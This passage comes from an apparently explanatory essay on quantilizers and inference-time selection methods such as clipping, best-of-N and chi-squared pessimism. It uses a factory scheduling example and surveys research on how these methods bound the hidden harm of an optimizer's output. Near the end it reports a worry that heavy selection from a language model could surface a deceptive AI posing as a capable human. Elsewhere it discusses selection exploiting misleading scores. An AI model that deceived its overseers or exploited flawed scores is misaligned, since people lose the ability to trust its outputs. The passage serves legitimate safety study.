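If the factory knows how likely the solver is to return each schedule, it can throw away some of the favourites. Each time the solver returns a near-optimal schedule x, the factory accepts it with probability

min(1, κ · Q(x)/S(x))

and otherwise runs the solver again. Here κ is a positive number that the factory chooses. This is called clipping. The chance that one run both produces x and passes the test is S(x) times that probability, which equals the smaller of S(x) and κ · Q(x). Adding this up over all schedules gives the acceptance rate a. The schedule that the factory finally uses is therefore x with probability

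min(S(x), κ · Q(x)) / a ≤ (κ/a) · Q(x)

So ρ is at most κ/a, and each accepted schedule takes 1/a runs on average.

For the solver that returns one schedule 5 per cent of the time, κ = 0.95 works well. The factory accepts that schedule about 2 per cent of the times the solver returns it, and accepts the other 999 almost always. This lowers ρ from 50 to 1 and the bound from 5,000 to 100. The overall acceptance rate is also 0.95, so the factory needs about one extra run for every 20.

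Clipping can't recover schedules that the solver never returns. If the solver reaches only half of the near-optimal set, a is at most κ/2, so no choice of κ can bring the limit on ρ below 2.

*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) traces ordinary rejection sampling to von Neumann. This method is stricter, because it makes κ small enough to reproduce the target exactly, and it takes 1/κ runs on average to accept one schedule. If the solver returns one near-optimal schedule a thousand times too rarely, the factory would need an average of at least 1,000 runs per accepted schedule to give that one its correct probability. A quantilizer doesn't need an exact match, because undersampling a schedule doesn't weaken the bound on harm.

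With κ = 1, the acceptance rate is 1 − δ, where δ is the total variation distance between S and Q, so ρ after clipping is at most 1/(1−δ). If δ is 0.01 and there are 2^40 near-optimal schedules, ρ can be in the billions before clipping but is at most about 1.01 afterwards. Block and Polyanskiy prove that a limit on total variation isn't enough to get arbitrarily close to the target by choosing among samples, but a quantilizer's user doesn't need to get that close.

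The hard part is finding S(x). A language model can supply it, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces. If several texts describe the same schedule, their probabilities have to be added. A heuristic that builds a schedule through random choices could record the probability of each choice, but if it can reach the same schedule by many routes, the probability of one route underestimates S(x). Overestimating S(x) only wastes runs, but underestimating it by a factor of 20 can leave a schedule at 20 times its cap even after clipping.

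Solver pools come with scores but not probabilities. The factory could estimate S(x) by counting how often each schedule comes back, but this works only if the near-optimal set is small enough to list, and then the factory could pick from the list instead. Clipping also doesn't protect against a fault in the program, because a program that returns one schedule too often by mistake will report the wrong probability for it.

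### Choosing among trusted draws

The factory could also sample without the solver. In best-of-N sampling, it draws N schedules independently from the base distribution and uses the one with the best score. As with the planner who kept her favourite of 20 runs, a schedule x can be chosen only if at least one draw produces it. The probability of that is at most N · γ(x), so the density ratio is at most N.

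Sriraman and Block's variant picks at random from the best k of the N draws. On average, x appears N · γ(x) times, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the density ratio is at most N/k.

The best of 1,000 draws and a random pick from the best 10 of 10,000 therefore have the same limit as the 0.001-quantilizer, and the factory's bound is 100 in all three cases. But the larger batch gives faster schedules than the smaller one. On average, 0.1 per cent of the base distribution beats the best of 1,000 draws, compared with 0.055 per cent for the random pick from the best 10 of 10,000 and 0.05 per cent for the exact quantilizer's choice.

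Neither proof depends on the score. A planner, a solver or a language model could choose among the N draws by any rule, even one that strongly favors overloading the cooling circuit, and the density ratio would still be at most N. In the variant, it could choose the k finalists by any rule, as long as the final pick among them is random.

But the rule must not alter the draws. Suppose a program improves each of 1,000 random schedules by swapping jobs. If every starting point leads to the same schedule, the program always returns it, with a density ratio of 1,000,000.

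Two other methods of choosing among a language model's answers put similar limits on the density ratio. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers, averaging μ + 1, and returns the best. The proof for best-of-N carries over with the average number of draws in place of N, so the density ratio is at most μ + 1. They also study soft best-of-n, which picks one of n answers, each with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can have more than e^λ times the weight of another, so the density ratio is at most e^λ however large n is.

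All of this requires N independent draws from the base distribution, and the factory can't easily produce even one. If the draws come from an almost-uniform sampler with multiplicative error ε, the limit rises to (1+ε) · N/k. Best-of-N suits problems where it is easy to draw a random solution and only modest selection is wanted.

### When large N fails

A limit of N on the density ratio offers little protection when N is large. In the earlier example, true quality equals an answer's rank, except that the top-ranked thousandth of answers are worthless. The top-ranked of 100 sampled answers is worthless about 10 per cent of the time, the top-ranked of 1,000 about 63 per cent, and the top-ranked of 10,000 almost always. But a random pick from the top-ranked 1 per cent of sampled answers is worthless at most 10 per cent of the time, whether there are 100 samples or a million.

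Huang and colleagues analyse best-of-N when the only thing known about the score is its mean squared error ε² under the base distribution. They compare it with some better policy whose average density ratio is C. If quality lies between 0 and 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that policy's average quality by at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term is the risk that the N draws contain nothing good enough, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the damage from misleading scores. Since the density ratio is at most N, the mean squared error of the chosen answer's score is at most N · ε², so its average error is at most √N · ε. If the typical error ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

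Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate. It maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base. The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by (score − λ)/β if the score is above a threshold λ, and by zero otherwise, with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. This resembles a quantilizer, except that the multiplier rises with the score above the threshold instead of staying constant. With scores between 0 and 1, the density ratio is at most 1 + 1/β, so β = 0.01 gives a limit of 101. Drawing more candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee, because β limits the density ratio and the number of candidates, N, affects only how accurately the program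 approximates the solution. With a similar penalty based on KL divergence, the density ratio can grow exponentially in 1/β.

The experiments are less decisive than the theory. Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 candidate answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four scoring models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With the largest scoring model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences aren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured their method, because they used its best β but didn't tune the number of candidates for best-of-N.

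Sriraman and Block judge best-of-N more favourably. They measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats a random answer from the base, and the scoring model's error by how often it ranks two random answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It still fails when N is too large, because the part of their limit due to scoring errors grows roughly in proportion to N. Their variant, which picks at random from the best N/M draws, replaces that term with M times the error rate, which stays fixed as N grows. They also prove that the chi-squared method's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than their variant's, even with the best β.

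The two papers measure different things, so they don't formally contradict each other, but they give different advice. One treats the weakness of best-of-N as fundamental, and the other calls it an artefact of the first paper's assumptions. They agree when answers are either right or wrong, because win rate and average quality are then equivalent. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why best-of-N did so well in their experiments.

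Win rate is the wrong measure for hidden harm because it ignores severity. A trading program that beats the base 99 times in 100 and crashes the market the other time has a win rate of 0.99 however bad the crash is. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a low rate of ranking errors doesn't ensure good average quality. But their variant is the better choice for someone who knows only the average hidden harm, because its cap of M on the density ratio limits expected harm directly. The chi-squared method makes better use of a known mean squared error, but someone running a factory is unlikely to know that error when the harms are unforeseen.

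Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the N at which true quality peaks. It takes true quality scores as input, so it can only protect against errors that somebody has already measured.

The same trade-off appears in newer work. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) chooses among N draws using estimated preferences between them, and its error bound is proportional to the preference model's error times a measure of how well the base covers good answers. Since it returns one of N draws, its density ratio is also at most N. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that cautious methods can prevent a model from finding outstanding answers when the score is informative. Likewise, if a factory's formal model is nearly perfect, caution would lengthen its finishing time for very little benefit.

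### The solver's record

All the bounds so far assume a base distribution that people have reason to trust. A factory that has used the same solver for years may have better reason to trust the solver's output than a uniform distribution over feasible schedules. In that case, the factory can use S as the base distribution. A single run then has a density ratio of 1 relative to this base, and the best of ten runs has a density ratio of at most 10.

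Suppose the factory has used 1,000 independent schedules from the solver and none caused harm. By the 3/n rule, it can be 95 per cent confident that the solver's rate of harm is below about 0.3 per cent. The best of ten runs is then harmful at most 3 per cent of the time. If no schedule can do more than 1,000 units of damage, expected damage is at most 3 units for a single run and 30 for the best of ten. Without a limit on damage, the record gives no upper bound on expected damage.

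This calculation doesn't involve the number of feasible schedules, any individual probability or ρ. It holds however unevenly the solver samples, because the record reflects that unevenness. If the solver returned one schedule 5 per cent of the time, the factory would have used that schedule about 50 times. The solver already optimizes, so its ordinary output is probably far better than a random feasible schedule, and the factory therefore needs much less further selection.

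The guarantee weakens quickly as selection increases. Keeping the risk at 3 per cent with the best of 1,000 runs would take 100,000 harmless uses. The extra runs also have to come from the same distribution as the runs in the record. If the factory has always used the default seed, nine of the ten seeds in a best-of-ten search have no record. Updating the solver or giving it more time could also change which solutions it tends to return.

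More seriously, the record may not carry over to new problems. Each of the 1,000 uses involved a different set of orders, so the 0.3 per cent is an average over problems like those. On a particular new problem, the solver might cause harm every time. Suppose the cooling circuit fails only in hot weather, and hot days made up 5 per cent of the record but now make up half of all days. This tenfold increase raises the limit on the rate of harm to 3 per cent, and to 30 per cent for the best of ten. If the record contains no hot days, it gives no limit for them.

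The working days may not be independent either. If the factory gets similar orders all week, 1,000 working days may provide only as much evidence as 200 independent uses, which raises the limit from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. Some damage, such as slow wear on a machine, may also have gone unrecorded.

A generative model used as a base raises the same worry. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but notes that the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. Heavier selection reaches outputs that are rarer under the base, and the post's author fears that these could include a deceptive AI posing as a very capable human. A commenter replies that this statistical trade-off probably matters little compared with the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with.

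The commenter's point applies to the factory too, since multiplying a bad record by ten is a smaller problem than having the wrong record. The trade-off still matters, though. If a model produces something dangerous once in 10,000 draws, a few hundred tests would probably miss it, but the best of 1,000 draws could return it nearly 10 per cent of the time. People who trust a model because it imitates humans also need to know how closely it does so, because it could produce some harmful action a million times more often than humans do, even if human behaviour is safe. Testing the model's own output removes the need for that comparison, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the tests.

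### Guarding against learnable harms

Quantilizing protects against every possible hidden cost, including one that falls on a single schedule for no describable reason, but real harms usually have some pattern. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post suggested requiring the sampler to guard only against cost functions that a program can learn. One could then train two programs together. The first would search for the cost function on which the current sampler most violates the bound, and the second would adjust the sampler in response.

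A reply described a similar game in which a second program bets on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution. The program names a set B of actions, wins 1 unit whenever the AI's action is in B, and loses M units whenever the base's action is in B. Its average gain is S(B) − M · γ(B), where S(B) and γ(B) are the probabilities that the AI's action and the base's action are in B. If the program could name any set, its best gain would be the hockey-stick divergence of the AI's distribution from the base. A program that can learn only some sets will gain less, and the difference is the remaining risk.

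For the factory, a simple restricted class might cover harms that occur when some pair of machines runs at full load together. With 50 machines there are 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the factory can compare how often this happens in the solver's schedules and in random feasible ones. If no pair runs at full load together more than r times as often under the solver, then for any harm that adds up damage from these pairs, the solver's expected damage is at most r times the base's. This bound holds even if nobody knows which pairs are harmful.

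Suppose the schedule that the solver returns 5 per cent of the time overloads the cooling circuit. The solver then runs those two machines together in about 5.9 per cent of its schedules, compared with 0.01 per cent under the base. The ratio is 586, below the 1,000 the designers accepted when they set q = 0.001, although the solver's density ratio is 50,000. If the other pairs also stay below 1,000, the factory has its original bound of 100 for this class of harms without changing the solver. The check requires random feasible schedules, perhaps 100,000 to see the rarest events about ten times, but only once rather than for every decision.

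The guarantee doesn't cover harms outside the class. If the favoured schedule triggers a software fault through its exact order of jobs, comparing pairs of machines won't reveal the fault, and expected damage can still be 50,000 times that of the base distribution.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a related setting in which a program sees batches of answers from a base policy, with labels showing which are acceptable, and must learn to pick an acceptable answer from a new batch. They assume that the base policy gives an acceptable answer with at least some fixed probability and that the true standard of acceptability belongs to a given class of standards. They prove that the program can learn a class exactly when the class's alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which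 the class contains every possible combination of verdicts on which answer in each pair is acceptable.

If any set of schedules might be harmful, the dimension for a single problem with 1,000,000 schedules is 500,000, because the schedules form that many separate pairs and any combination of verdicts on those pairs is possible. If the only possibilities are 1,225 rules, each forbidding one pair of machines, there is far less to learn, and the dimension is at most 10, because 11 pairs of schedules would need 2^11 = 2,048 different rules. But the method of Hanneke and colleagues needs labelled examples, so someone must be able to recognize the harm on seeing it, which comparing event rates doesn't require.

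### Tightening the model

The remaining remedy is to reduce the expected harm of the base distribution without changing the sampler. Suppose the modellers add a general limit on heat output, which happens to exclude 90 of the 100 schedules that overload the cooling circuit and hardly any others. The base's expected damage falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which lowers every bound tenfold. The exact quantilizer's bound falls from 100 to 10, and the bound for the solver with a favourite falls from 5,000 to 500. The limit does not make the solver sample more evenly, so if the favourite still has a 5 per cent share of the same number of near-optimal schedules, ρ is still 50.

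Lowering the bound may not reduce the actual damage. If the favourite is one of the ten harmful schedules that survive, the solver still causes at least 50 units of expected damage. A program that always returns the model's fastest schedule may not become any safer, because a single surviving harmful schedule that is faster than every safe one keeps the optimum harmful. The exact quantilizer's expected damage falls with every harmful schedule that the modellers remove from its near-optimal set, as long as harmless ones remain to take its place.

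Tightening can also increase the base's expected damage. If a safety margin excludes half of the harmless schedules and none of the harmful ones, that damage doubles to 0.2. Margins are worth adding when modellers have some idea of where the model is wrong, for example in coefficients that come from measurements. In the NETLIB problems, protecting against small errors in such coefficients worsened the objective by at most 1 per cent.

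### Matching remedies to problems

The right remedy depends mostly on what the factory can find out about its solver and its base distribution. In the table, a is the acceptance rate, and n is the number of solver runs from which the factory picks the best.

| Situation | Remedy | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The near-optimal set is small enough to list | List it without repeats and pick uniformly | ρ = 1 | A complete search |
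| The problem is a Boolean formula of manageable size | Hashing-based sampling | ρ close to 1 or a small constant, depending on the method | Many solver calls per draw |
| The sampler reports its own probabilities | Clipping | ρ at most κ/a | 1/a runs per schedule |
| Random draws from a trusted base are cheap | Random pick from the best k of N draws | Density ratio at most N/k | N draws per decision |
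| The solver has a long, harmless record on similar problems | Best of n solver runs | Rate of harm at most n times the recorded limit | Years of monitored use |
| Harm probably follows a simple pattern | Compare event rates under the solver and the base | A cap on expected damage, for harms in the chosen class only | A large batch of base draws, once |
| Modellers suspect where the model is wrong | Add constraints or safety margins | Lower expected damage under the base if the constraints remove mostly harmful solutions, with no limit on ρ | Some loss of performance |
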